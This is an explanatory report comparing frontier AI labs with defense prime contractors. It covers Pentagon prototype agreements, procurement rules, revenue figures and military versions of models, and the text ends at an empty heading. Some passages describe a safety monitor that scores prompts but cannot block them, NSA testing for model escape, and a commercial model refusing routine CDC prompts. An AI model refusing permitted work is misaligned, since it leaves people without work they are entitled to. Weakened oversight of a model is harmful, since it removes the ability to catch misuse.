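# Frontier AI Labs as Defense Prime Contractors

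## What a prime contractor is

A prime contractor is the company that holds a contract with the government and is responsible to it for all the work, including what subcontractors do. Procurement law uses the term broadly, so a firm that sells office chairs to the army is the prime contractor on that contract. In common use, "the primes" are a handful of companies, such as Lockheed Martin and RTX (the parent of Raytheon), that build the major American weapons and depend on the US military for much of their business.

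Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Since 2025, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has bought models and engineering help directly from them. Some observers expect the labs to become like Lockheed, a private firm whose main business, secrets and priorities follow the needs of one government customer. Judging that forecast requires knowing how existing prime contractors operate.

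### One missile and its makers

The PAC-3 MSE is an interceptor for the Patriot air-defense system. It destroys incoming missiles and aircraft by colliding with them. The US Army and several allied countries buy it, and Lockheed Martin is the prime contractor. In January, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a seven-year agreement with the government to raise yearly capacity from about 600 interceptors to 2,000. By October, a multi-year production award accounted for $52.5 billion of the company's orders, according to its third-quarter results (Lockheed Martin, 2026).

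Lockheed buys some of the missile's parts from other companies. Boeing makes the seeker, the sensor whose measurements guide the interceptor to its target. L3Harris makes the rocket motor and the small steering motors under a seven-year contract worth $4.7 billion, according to ExecutiveBiz's *L3Harris Lands $4.7B Lockheed Martin Contract to Produce PAC-3 MSE Propulsion Systems*. L3Harris is a subcontractor because it signed that contract with Lockheed rather than the Pentagon. Subcontractors buy parts from their own component suppliers. Further down the supply chain, commercial vendors sell aluminum, titanium or semiconductors to weapons makers on much the same terms as to other customers.

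Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US securities regulators, says the company passes the regulatory requirements in its prime contracts down to its suppliers. If a supplier fails, the government can terminate Lockheed's contract for default. A subcontractor that does everything it promised still risks the government canceling the prime contract above it.

The same company can be a prime contractor on one program and a lower-tier supplier on another. Boeing is a supplier on the PAC-3 and a prime on many aircraft, and Lockheed notes that a firm that loses a competition sometimes becomes a subcontractor to the winner.

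In 2026 the Pentagon also began to negotiate directly with primes' suppliers. Breaking Defense reports that the seeker had been a chokepoint in PAC-3 production, and that in April the Pentagon signed a seven-year framework agreement with Boeing, the seeker's supplier, whereas it usually negotiates only with the prime. The Department of War said the deal applied a new strategy of engaging key suppliers at every level. Lockheed remained the prime, and Boeing (2026) described the three parties as negotiating toward a multi-year contract. So a company can deal directly with the Pentagon, and be very important to it, and still be a supplier of one part. The same could be true of a lab that announces an agreement with the military.

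### Living from one customer

Lockheed sells almost entirely to governments. In 2025 it drew 72% of its sales from the US government, including 63% from the Pentagon, and its other main customers were allied states. The F-35 fighter accounted for 27% of sales. Lockheed's backlog of unfilled orders reached a record $292 billion in October 2026. Sales for the first nine months of that year were $58.8 billion, so the backlog equals more than three and a half years of sales at that pace.

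RTX is a more mixed case. It came out of the 2020 merger of Raytheon and United Technologies, a maker of aircraft engines and parts. Of its three divisions, Raytheon, the defense division, had the smallest adjusted sales in 2025: $28.0 billion, against $30.2 billion at Collins Aerospace and $32.9 billion at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, according to RTX's annual report. The other two also have military customers, so the division figures understate the defense business. RTX's backlog was $268 billion at the end of 2025, of which $107 billion was defense (RTX, 2026). By October it was $340 billion, of which $164 billion was defense (RTX, 2026). The defense share of the backlog rose from 40% to 48% in nine months. RTX is still regarded as a prime, so a lab would not have to depend on defense as much as Lockheed does to count as one.

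The type of contract determines who pays for cost overruns. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, often called cost-plus, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee. Under a firm fixed-price contract, the contractor receives an agreed price and pays for any overrun. Under a fixed-price incentive contract, the two sides share savings and overruns by a formula up to a ceiling price, and the contractor pays for everything above it. If the formula is an even split, the contractor pays $5 million of a $10 million overrun that stays below the ceiling. Lockheed's development programs often use cost-reimbursement contracts because nobody can reliably predict what a new design will cost, while production contracts tend to be fixed-price.

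When the government reimburses a company's costs, it checks what they were. Contractors like Lockheed must therefore certify their cost and pricing data in certain negotiations, follow accounting standards specific to government work, and submit their accounting, estimating and purchasing systems for approval. Pentagon auditors can spend years on a single review and may recommend that the company repay money.

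Other rules reach further into the firm:

- The government can end any contract at its convenience. It then generally owes the contractor its costs to date and a profit on them.
- Work sometimes starts before the parties have agreed on terms or price. If they never agree, the government can set the terms alone, subject to appeal, and Lockheed says that it has done so in the past.
- The government acquires certain rights in inventions and other intellectual property that contractors develop with its money, and it may let their competitors use them.
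- Lockheed cannot describe part of its business in public because the work is classified. It cannot even insure government property on those contracts against loss, since it may not tell commercial insurers what they would be covering.
- An executive order that Lockheed described in the same filing could limit dividends, share buybacks and executive pay at contractors whose performance the Pentagon finds wanting.

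Congress appropriates money year by year, even for contracts that run much longer. The *ceiling* of an agreement, the figure press releases usually give, is the most the government may pay under it. The *obligation* is what the government has legally committed so far, and a contractor that spends beyond it may not get the money back.

### Why there are so few of them

Much of the weapons trade, at least inside the United States, is close to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, because private customers don't buy weapons such as ballistic missiles and foreign sales need the U.S. government's permission. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) notes that the Pentagon is often the only customer for a product.

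The same document reports that the number of aerospace and defense primes fell from 51 to five in the 1990s, leaving Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged to form Lockheed Martin in 1995. The United States had 13 makers of tactical missiles in 1990 and three by 1998. Between 1990 and 2020, the number of U.S. surface warship builders fell from eight to two, and the number of tracked combat vehicle makers fell from three to one.

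Falling budgets caused much of this consolidation. Mergers in the industry averaged $10–11 billion a year when defense spending was shrinking, compared with $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after September 11, 2001. The long life of weapons programs caused the rest. New fighters and missiles come up for competition so rarely that a losing bidder may have to keep a design team idle for years, and many left the market instead.

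That second mechanism works only on a firm that has no other customers to turn to. A lab that lost a Pentagon competition could go on selling the same model to banks and hospitals. The frontier AI market resembles the defense market after 1998 in that only a few companies can make the product, but it has many buyers, and a prime is dependent because it has few.

Concentration also made the Pentagon dependent on the surviving primes, which already depended on it. Over the ten years to 2021 the Pentagon awarded about 54% of its contract dollars competitively, but for major weapons and equipment the share was 15–40%. It often has to return to the original maker for spares and upgrades, and it complains of "vendor-lock", in which a company uses its rights in technical data to keep rivals out. The effect on prices is less clear, since the studies the Pentagon reviewed found no strong correlation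 between consolidation and program pricing. The Pentagon worries more about interrupted supply and weaker incentives to innovate.

### Selling to the military without living from it

The labs could also follow the big cloud companies, for which military sales are a small part of the business. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for its main cloud-computing contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, with a ceiling of $9 billion for all four over several years. Microsoft reported revenue of about $282 billion for the year to June 2025, and Amazon $638 billion for 2024. Even if one company received the full $9 billion in a single year, it would equal about 3% of Microsoft's revenue or 1.4% of Amazon's. This leaves out other military business, such as office software, but either company would need a great deal of it for the military's share of its revenue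 to come near RTX's.

Amazon and Microsoft run separate data centers with cleared staff for Secret and Top Secret work, and large parts of the military would have trouble operating without them. Each company has adapted part of its business to military work and left the rest unchanged. A dispute with the Pentagon would cost them money and damage their standing, but it would not threaten their existence. For a lab with a large civilian business, this is the obvious alternative to Lockheed's position, so any evidence for the forecast has to distinguish between the two.

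### From prohibition to prototype

The labs came to defense work late, and two of them had at first restricted it. Google adopted principles in 2018 that included a promise not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. OpenAI's terms of service prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words and kept a narrower ban on developing weapons. Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, a few months after Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies. In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed prototype agreements with the Pentagon, each worth up to $200 million, as The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* recounts.

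Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already compared the labs to the primes in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence, because he thought the technology would prove decisive in war and that private companies could not protect it from foreign spies. He thought the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might look like Boeing's or Lockheed's, perhaps through defense contracts or a joint venture with the cloud companies, and that the project did not require literal nationalization.

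His two examples differ in how much they depend on the Pentagon. Most of Lockheed's business comes from it, while Boeing also has a very large airliner business. A lab "like Boeing" could therefore keep civilian customers and commercial plans of its own, which a lab "like Lockheed" would mostly lack.

In August 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis argued in *Soft Nationalization* that Washington was unlikely to take ownership of the labs and would instead gain control of them gradually, through regulation, security requirements and other means. This claim is related to Aschenbrenner's comparison but distinct from it, because how much a government buys from a company doesn't determine how much control it has over that company.

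The contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit have since given the forecast some support. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies machine learning and war, concluded from them that the labs are "far more closely integrated" into the Pentagon's AI development than outsiders had understood. But close integration is easier to achieve than dependence. The ceiling of each lab's 2025 agreement is less than Lockheed's average daily sales in the third quarter of 2026, which were about $228 million.

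What counts as a prime contractor may also be changing. Lockheed tells its investors that it faces more competition from startups and other newcomers, and that the Pentagon increasingly uses "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most federal procurement rules. If the military learns to buy in commercial ways, it may rely on the labs without making them resemble the five firms of 1998.

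### Six features of a prime

Six features distinguish a prime contractor like Lockheed from a company that merely sells to the Pentagon. This report tests the later cases against them.

| Feature | Counts for prime status | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue dependence | Losing government work would force the lab to shrink or change its plans | Military income is a few percent of the total, as at the cloud companies |
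| Contract form | Long development or production contracts, with reimbursed costs and audited books | Short prototypes, licenses and subscriptions at commercial prices |
| Place in the supply chain | The lab signs with the Pentagon and answers for other firms' work | The lab supplies a model to a cloud company or to a defense integrator, a firm that combines others' components into a military system |
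| Security rules | Clearances, limits on foreign investors and limits on publication reach the lab's main research | The rules bind a separate unit, or only the company that hosts the model |
| Control over design and use | The Pentagon sets requirements for the model and decides what it may do | The lab designs for the general market and enforces its own limits on use |
| Political ties | The lab's prospects hang on budget lines and on the favor of officials | The lab can fall out with an administration and keep most of its business |

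Money obligated is a better measure of a lab's defense revenue than contract ceilings, which indicate little about actual spending. There is no natural cutoff for the share of defense business that makes a lab a prime contractor. A lab with half of its orders from defense would resemble RTX, and one with 3% would resemble Microsoft. For a lab in between, whether the share is rising or falling probably matters more than its size.

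Holding an other transaction agreement is weak evidence that a company is not a prime contractor. These agreements free a company from most of the accounting requirements that Lockheed must meet. But a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition, and the established primes sign these agreements too. What happens after the prototype is better evidence of whether a company is a prime.

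Control needs the most care to judge, because the government has power over every company, whether or not it is a customer. It can restrict exports or open an investigation, for example. Using such a power on a lab shows that the state can make the lab do what it wants, as Convergence Analysis predicted. But this pressure is evidence of prime status only when it works through the purchase, as when a lab changes its model or usage rules to keep a contract. Revenue and control therefore deserve more weight than the other features, and political ties deserve the least because nearly every large American company lobbies.

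Security rules may restrict a lab more than a cloud company. Amazon can isolate a data center and run the rest of its business as before. A lab can isolate the computers that run a military version of its model, and can train that version further in isolation, but the version still comes from the same research and the same large training run as the product it sells to everyone else. If secrecy rules extended to that shared research and training, they would bind the whole company, even if little of its income came from the Pentagon.

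## The 2025 Pentagon prototype agreements

OpenAI was the first of the four labs to sign. On June 16, 2025, the Pentagon's daily list of awards included an agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million, for prototype AI in "both warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" means the department's offices and administration). The next day, an official at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office behind the award, said more frontier AI deals were coming, DefenseScoop reported. On July 14, the CDAO (2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million, which brought the combined ceiling to $800 million.

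The CDAO wanted the companies to help develop "agentic AI workflows". In these workflows, a model carries out a multi-step task, such as searching maintenance records, ordering a part and drafting a report, with less human direction than a chatbot needs.

OpenAI described its agreement in milder terms than the Pentagon did. In a blog post quoted by The Washington Times, the company mentioned health care for service members and their families, program and acquisition data, and cyber defense. It also said that every use had to comply with its usage policies (Breaking Defense, 2025), thereby claiming from the start a right to limit what the military did with its models.

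### What the companies promised

The announcements left out the terms. The Intercept obtained many of them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The suit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the four agreements and their amendments.

One of those documents, a 2026 amendment containing the phrase "minimal refusal rates", may not be final. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft that OpenAI rejected, but the request covered only final, signed contracts, and none of the pages is marked as a draft. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not final. The dispute does not affect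 the terms that all four 2025 agreements share.

Under those terms, each company builds prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications run from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. The companies also agreed to a good deal of work that looks more like consulting than software development:

- **Information sharing.** The Pentagon may give the labs test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return the labs comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI, in classified settings as well as unclassified ones.
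- **Risk forecasting.** The labs predict the dangers that their next models might bring, so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise".
- **Tabletop exercises.** Engineers and policy experts from the labs play through simulated situations with military staff.
- **Training.** The labs give seminars and technical briefings. Google's were to include several on the responsible use of AI.

The amendment that OpenAI signed on February 27, 2026 added a clause that lets the company embed engineers in places such as combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

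The labs advise the Pentagon on how to adopt a product they sell. Lockheed also talks to the Pentagon about future weapons, but the labs' advisory role is unusually broad. Ordinary procurement rules generally restrict a company from competing for a contract whose requirements it helped write. Those rules don't automatically apply to other transaction agreements, although the parties can include similar limits.

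Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to the risk forecasting in particular. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products, and that so far they have given little evidence for their forecasts and have focused on risks that serve their interests, such as an AI arms race. She would prefer independent assessments. The Pentagon has a reason to ask the labs, since they know things about their unreleased models that no outsider knows, but it has less reason to rely on their answers alone.

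The most important phrase for the question of control is probably "iterative refinement of frontier AI models", which the agreements link to intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. It could mean adjusting a separate copy for military users while leaving the main product unchanged, or using military feedback to shape the models everyone uses. The redactions make it hard to tell which, and later versions of the agreements added deliverables that the government redacted entirely.

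### How an other transaction agreement works

All four labs signed other transaction agreements, so named because they are not ordinary contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code authorizes the Pentagon to sign them for prototypes.

The Pentagon first needs a prototype project that bears on military effectiveness. The law defines "prototype" loosely enough to include a pilot or a new military application of a commercial product, so an existing language model can qualify. The project must then meet at least one of four conditions:

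1. A "nontraditional defense contractor" or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
2. All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
3. Someone other than the federal government pays at least a third of the cost.
4. A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A company of any size counts as nontraditional if, for at least a year, it has performed no Pentagon contract or subcontract that was subject to full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards, the rules for how contractors measure and assign costs. The federal record of OpenAI's agreement lists OpenAI as a large business and lists significant nontraditional participation. A traditional contractor such as Lockheed can also use prototype agreements, but it needs a nontraditional partner, outside funding or an exception.

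Once a project qualifies, most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases, does not apply. Neither do the Cost Accounting Standards, the duty to certify cost data, or the standard rules on patents and contract disputes. Losing bidders have fewer ways to protest. Laws on fraud, export controls and the use of appropriated money still apply, and the Pentagon must hold a competition where practicable.

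Larger agreements need higher approval. When the labs signed, an agreement expected to cost more than $100 million required a written finding by the agency's senior procurement executive that the special authority was essential to the project's success. One above $500 million required an under secretary's approval and advance notice to Congress. The labs' agreements, at $200 million each, were below the $500 million threshold. A single agreement for the combined $800 million would have exceeded it, but separate agreements with competing companies are normal and no sign that anyone wanted to avoid Congress.

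The largest benefit to a supplier may be the chance to receive a production contract after the prototype without a new competition. The Pentagon can award one if it chose the prototype participants competitively and they completed the work successfully. The production contract can be another flexible agreement or an ordinary contract under the full procurement rules.

Microsoft followed this path with an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, which it began as a prototype in 2018. The production agreement had a ceiling of $22 billion, so other transaction agreements can be as large as a major weapons program. The journalist Poulson calls the headset program ill-fated in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*.

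### The Tradewinds marketplace

A company can also enter this system through Tradewinds, a purchasing program run by the CDAO. Infobae describes the process, citing an investigation by Wired. A company uploads a video of up to five minutes explaining how its product meets one of the Pentagon's current priorities. Evaluators review submissions at least once a month and place those they accept on a marketplace that only people with government or military email addresses can open.

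Products on the marketplace have "post-competitive" status. Scale AI's *Contracts*, the company's guide for officials on how to buy from it, says officials can buy these products much like a sole-source purchase, without further justification. The evaluation of the video counts as the competition, so an official can then go straight to negotiating with the vendor. One defense official told Wired that some awards had taken less than a week.

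The administrative work before an award takes longer on average, and in fiscal 2024 it took 51 days, according to Tradewinds. Awards that year totaled $200 million, and 88% of awards went to nontraditional vendors. Of 967 videos submitted by September 2024, 395 had become available for purchase, so evaluators turned many away. Infobae, citing the newsletter AI Weekly, reports that total awards had passed $3.26 billion by February 2026.

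This process is less competitive than the contest for a new fighter jet. Evaluators compare a product with a stated need, and rivals don't have to bid for the same job. In principle, a company could go from a five-minute video to a prototype and then to a production contract without facing a rival bid.

It is unclear whether any lab won its 2025 agreement through Tradewinds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all take part in it, but none has confirmed winning its agreement that way. A better-documented case is Agile Defense, an IT contractor with more than 1,500 staff, which announced in May 2026 that it had won a one-year prototype agreement through Tradewinds to build agentic workflows for the CDAO (Agile Defense, 2026). The agreement's initial value was $2 million, almost exactly what the CDAO had committed to OpenAI.

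### Compared with a cost-plus contract

The established primes often develop new weapons under cost-plus contracts, whereas OpenAI's agreement was for a "fixed amount".

| | Cost-plus contract | Fixed-amount prototype agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Pentagon auditors examine the contractor's costs and systems | No routine cost audit. Above $5 million, Congress's auditors may inspect records, except at some companies with no other audited government work |
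| Accounting standards | Usually apply on large contracts | Do not apply |
| Data rights | Standard clauses give the government more rights the more of the development it pays for | The parties negotiate them |
| Profit | A fee on top of costs. The law caps a fixed fee at 15% of estimated cost for research and 10% for most other work | No legal cap. The company keeps whatever it doesn't spend |
| Risk | The government pays for allowable overruns | The company pays for overruns |
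| Public reporting | The federal procurement database and the public site USASpending, unless classified | The procurement database, but not USASpending |

The prototype agreement lets a lab sell to the Pentagon without rebuilding its accounting system, opening its payroll to auditors or justifying its profit margin. The lab can also settle ownership rights in advance. Its most valuable assets are its model's parameters and its training methods. Because it developed these with private money, it would keep strong rights in them even under the standard clauses, but negotiated terms leave less room for later disputes.

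The risk of cost overruns is also smaller for a lab than for a missile maker, because the lab has already done the expensive part, training the model, and has other customers to pay for it.

A cost-plus contract ties the two sides together more closely. The government sees the contractor's costs and can refuse to pay some of them. The contractor is protected from most overruns, but it needs accountants and compliance staff whose skills are of little use with other customers. After spending years building up that staff, a company has a reason to keep winning contracts that require it. It may also lose its nontraditional status, which would make flexible prototype agreements harder to get. A large cost-plus contract would therefore move a lab toward Lockheed's position in a way that a prototype agreement doesn't.

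The Pentagon also benefits from this flexibility. Because almost everything is negotiable, it can ask for terms that no standard clause contains, including terms on how a model behaves and what the vendor may forbid. Its 2026 break with Anthropic began in such a negotiation, over an amendment to the company's prototype agreement. A prototype agreement keeps auditors out of a lab's accounts but does little to protect the lab's rules on use, which depend on how much each side wants the deal.

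### The money

The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 when it signed OpenAI's agreement, about 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial website's copy of the federal record, lists two later changes, an extension of the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and a $1 increase in value. The record was last modified on March 31, 2026, a month after OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks, and still listed a total of about $2 million.

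OpenAI also has a far less publicized award from Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. In October 2025 the command obligated $3.5 million for a year of "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. Poulson notes that this is roughly 75% more than the obligation under OpenAI's better-known agreement. Obligations under the two awards total $5.5 million.

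Even the full $200 million ceiling would be small for these companies. Spread over two years, it comes to $100 million a year. OpenAI said in June 2025, the month it signed, that its annualized revenue had reached $10 billion, so the agreement at its maximum would have added about 1%. The $5.5 million obligated is about 0.055% of that revenue. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, $100 million is about 0.03%.

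The ceiling could have mattered more to Anthropic, the smaller company. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If its agreement also ran for two years, $100 million a year would have been about 2% of that. But Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports, and $35 billion in the twelve months to September. The same $100 million would have been 0.3% of that twelve-month revenue. By then more than 1,900 customers were each bringing in at least $1 million a year, so a customer that paid $2 million would hardly have stood out.

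Anthropic gets less than 1% of its annual revenue from contracts with government agencies, according to a Reuters report, carried by Mint, on the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Lockheed, by comparison, gets 72% of its sales from the US government. Anthropic's government revenue would be less than $46 million based on its 2025 revenue, or less than $350 million based on the twelve months to September 2026, although in February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models.

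The prospectus figure is better evidence than the contract records, because the records leave out several kinds of spending:

- Classified awards may not appear at all.
- When the military reaches a lab's model through another company's platform, the record names that company. The CDAO's July 2025 announcement mentioned several such routes, including an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage.
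- USASpending omits other transaction agreements because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

Poulson reports that the Trump administration has been phasing out anonymous access to the procurement database that does include them, so readers now need a government login. The entries also contain errors. HigherGov's copy places OpenAI's work in Las Vegas, while the Pentagon's announcement places most of it around Washington. The copy also lists the agreement's potential value as $2 million, although the announcement reprinted on the same page gives $200 million. A security researcher planted fictitious subawards to OpenAI in the official data to expose a weakness, and they were still there when Poulson wrote.

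The missing spending could make OpenAI's military revenue several times larger than the public total, but that would still be a tiny share of the company's revenue. To supply even 3% of $10 billion, the Pentagon would have to pay OpenAI $300 million a year, more than 50 times what the two awards obligated. Anthropic's figure may also be incomplete, because "government agency contracts" may exclude sales through cloud companies and integrators. But it should include direct classified contracts, which companies count as ordinary revenue.

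A production award would be a better sign of a lasting business, but none of the four labs appears to have announced one by late October 2026. In May 2026, the Pentagon made further agreements with AI companies, not including Anthropic, for its classified networks, but DW did not report their value. These agreements are evidence that the military wants the models on its most sensitive systems, but until the government discloses an amount, it is hard to tell from them whether a lab could eventually support itself on such work.

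### Speed and secrecy

The Pentagon justifies these agreements on the grounds that AI changes quickly. Labs release new models every few months, so a purchase that takes two years may deliver an obsolete one. The CDAO presented the July 2025 awards as proof that defense buying "can move at the speed of emerging technology".

Getting technology companies to bid at all is also a problem. The Pentagon set up a Silicon Valley office to encourage them, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) calls the results mixed and points to Google, where staff and management clashed over Project Maven. Lighter rules would not have settled that dispute, which was about the ethics of the work, but they do remove the need to rebuild an accounting system, which few companies would do for a first payment of $2 million.

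In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that included powers to remove barriers to rapid deployment, according to *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, by the lawyers Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026). The priorities on Tradewinds changed with the strategy. The program had sought products that promoted a culture of responsible AI under the Biden administration, but in 2026 it sought technology to make the forces more lethal and agents to help select targets, according to Infobae.

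Critics think the Pentagon is giving up too much for speed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls Hegseth's procurement methods faster but riskier. Procurement specialists quoted in the Wired investigation said that poor public reporting makes it hard to learn what other transaction agreements cost or to hold anyone accountable for them. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argues that oversight during the purchase and training of a military AI system can determine whether the system succeeds. The center considered the government's rules inadequate even before Trump took office.

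Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, says that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws or regulations. The university's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) calls this "regulation by contract", and Tillipman doubts that it suits questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract binds only its parties, who can amend it whenever they both agree, without the public debate that legislators hold over a statute.

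The form of agreement explains only part of this secrecy. It is why the awards are missing from USASpending and why nobody publishes audited costs. The government based the redactions on military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, and could have redacted an ordinary contract on the same grounds. Congress could require better reporting of the money without slowing down the awards. The terms of use are harder to make public because the Pentagon and the companies both have reasons to keep them private. In September 2026 The Intercept had OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, with large parts blacked out, and was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

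## Government versions of frontier models on GenAI.mil

Pentagon staff cannot put sensitive documents into the ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini because those services run on computers the government has not approved for such data. Each of the four labs therefore sells a government version of its model. The Pentagon offers three of these versions on GenAI.mil, a website for its roughly 3 million military and civilian personnel, and also runs the labs' models on classified networks.

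A government version can differ from the public one in the model itself, in the computers that run it, or only in the terms of use. A model trained only for the military would resemble a missile program, while an ordinary model on approved computers is closer to what cloud companies sell.

### What each lab changes

Anthropic describes the largest changes to its models. It announced Claude Gov in June 2025 for customers who work in classified environments, and says it built the models based on government customers' feedback. They refuse less often when handling classified material, understand intelligence and defense documents better, and perform better on certain languages and cybersecurity data. The company says they went through the same safety testing as its other models. They can run on Top Secret systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national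 security focus* (2025).

Fewer refusals matter in this work because a commercial model may refuse to process a document marked Secret, which would be a leak in most people's hands but is routine reading for an intelligence analyst. Civilian agencies have had similar trouble. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

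That episode appears in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided most of Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The order also lists undisputed facts about Claude Gov's safety stack (the filters, monitors and rules around the model). The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

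The government versions also have looser terms. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers of Claude allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not technically enforce those limits or directly see how the military used the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told an appeals court that it has no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

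OpenAI released its first government product, ChatGPT Gov, in January 2025, and agencies could run it in their own accounts on Microsoft's cloud. The military version is ChatGPT Mil. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes it as a custom version of ChatGPT that runs on approved government cloud computers, with safeguards in both the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses". A defense official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) said that engineers had built it to be separate from the commercial model. He was explaining why sensitive data needed its own environment, so his remark is weak evidence that OpenAI trained the model differently. OpenAI lists no new abilities like those Anthropic claims for Claude Gov, and the Pentagon advertises "a familiar commercial experience".

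Google seems to have changed the least. Google Cloud (2025) presents Gemini for Government as a combination of its models, agent-building tools and commercial cloud, which already had approval for sensitive unclassified data. On GenAI.mil, the product can check its answers against Google search results.

xAI unveiled Grok for Government in July 2025, just after it won its prototype agreement, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported. The product now carries the name Starshield AI, and xAI has become part of SpaceX. The Department of War lists several levels of reasoning, saved projects and reusable "playbooks" among its features, which would be useful in any large office. An earlier announcement, the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, had also promised real-time information from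 the social network X. The list of features at launch left that out.

### Who has to approve them

Most of the approvals concern the computers that run a model and the people who look after them:

1. **FedRAMP.** The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program sets common security requirements for cloud services, so that each agency need not start its own review from scratch. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, runs the program. FedRAMP High is the top level, for unclassified data whose loss could do severe harm.
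2. **Impact Levels 4 and 5.** The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, adds military requirements and grants a provisional authorization. Both levels cover "controlled unclassified information", such as personnel records and contract files, and level 5 is for the more sensitive part of it.
3. **Impact Level 6.** DISA also authorizes clouds for data up to Secret. The provider must separate these computers from the public internet and staff them with cleared people.
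4. **Top Secret networks.** DISA's official scale stops at level 6. Breaking Defense calls "Impact Level 7" a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The intelligence agency or military organization responsible for such a network decides what may run on it.
5. **Authority to operate.** An approved cloud does not by itself entitle anyone to use a particular product on it. A senior official in the organization that runs the system reviews the remaining risks and, if they are acceptable, signs an authority to operate.

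Claude received FedRAMP High and Impact Level 4 and 5 authorizations in June 2025. To work on classified projects, Anthropic itself also needed a facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting.

A former defense official who took part in such tests told Nextgov/FCW that the technical preparation is "arduous". The Pentagon has to find computing power, track users and what each may see, and anticipate their requests. DISA builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could escape.

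A lab can avoid much of this work by using a cloud company's approved environment. The cloud company already has the locked buildings, network monitoring and cleared administrators, so reviewers can focus on what the lab adds. A lab working alone would need its own isolated data center, which is hard to justify for a customer that brings in perhaps 1% of the lab's revenue. Google differs because it owns both the model and the cloud.

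Defense integrators and smaller middlemen do similar work further up the supply chain. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms since March 2025, and Anthropic named Palantir as a partner that built Claude into work on classified networks. Fortune (2026) quotes Nicolas Chaillan, founder of the AI platform Ask Sage, who estimates that making commercial models safe for government data is "probably a $2 billion market". Chaillan sells in that market and may be overstating its size, but his figure is two and a half times the combined ceiling of the labs' 2025 prototype agreements. Some military spending on frontier AI therefore goes to companies that don't train frontier models.

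### From one chatbot to three

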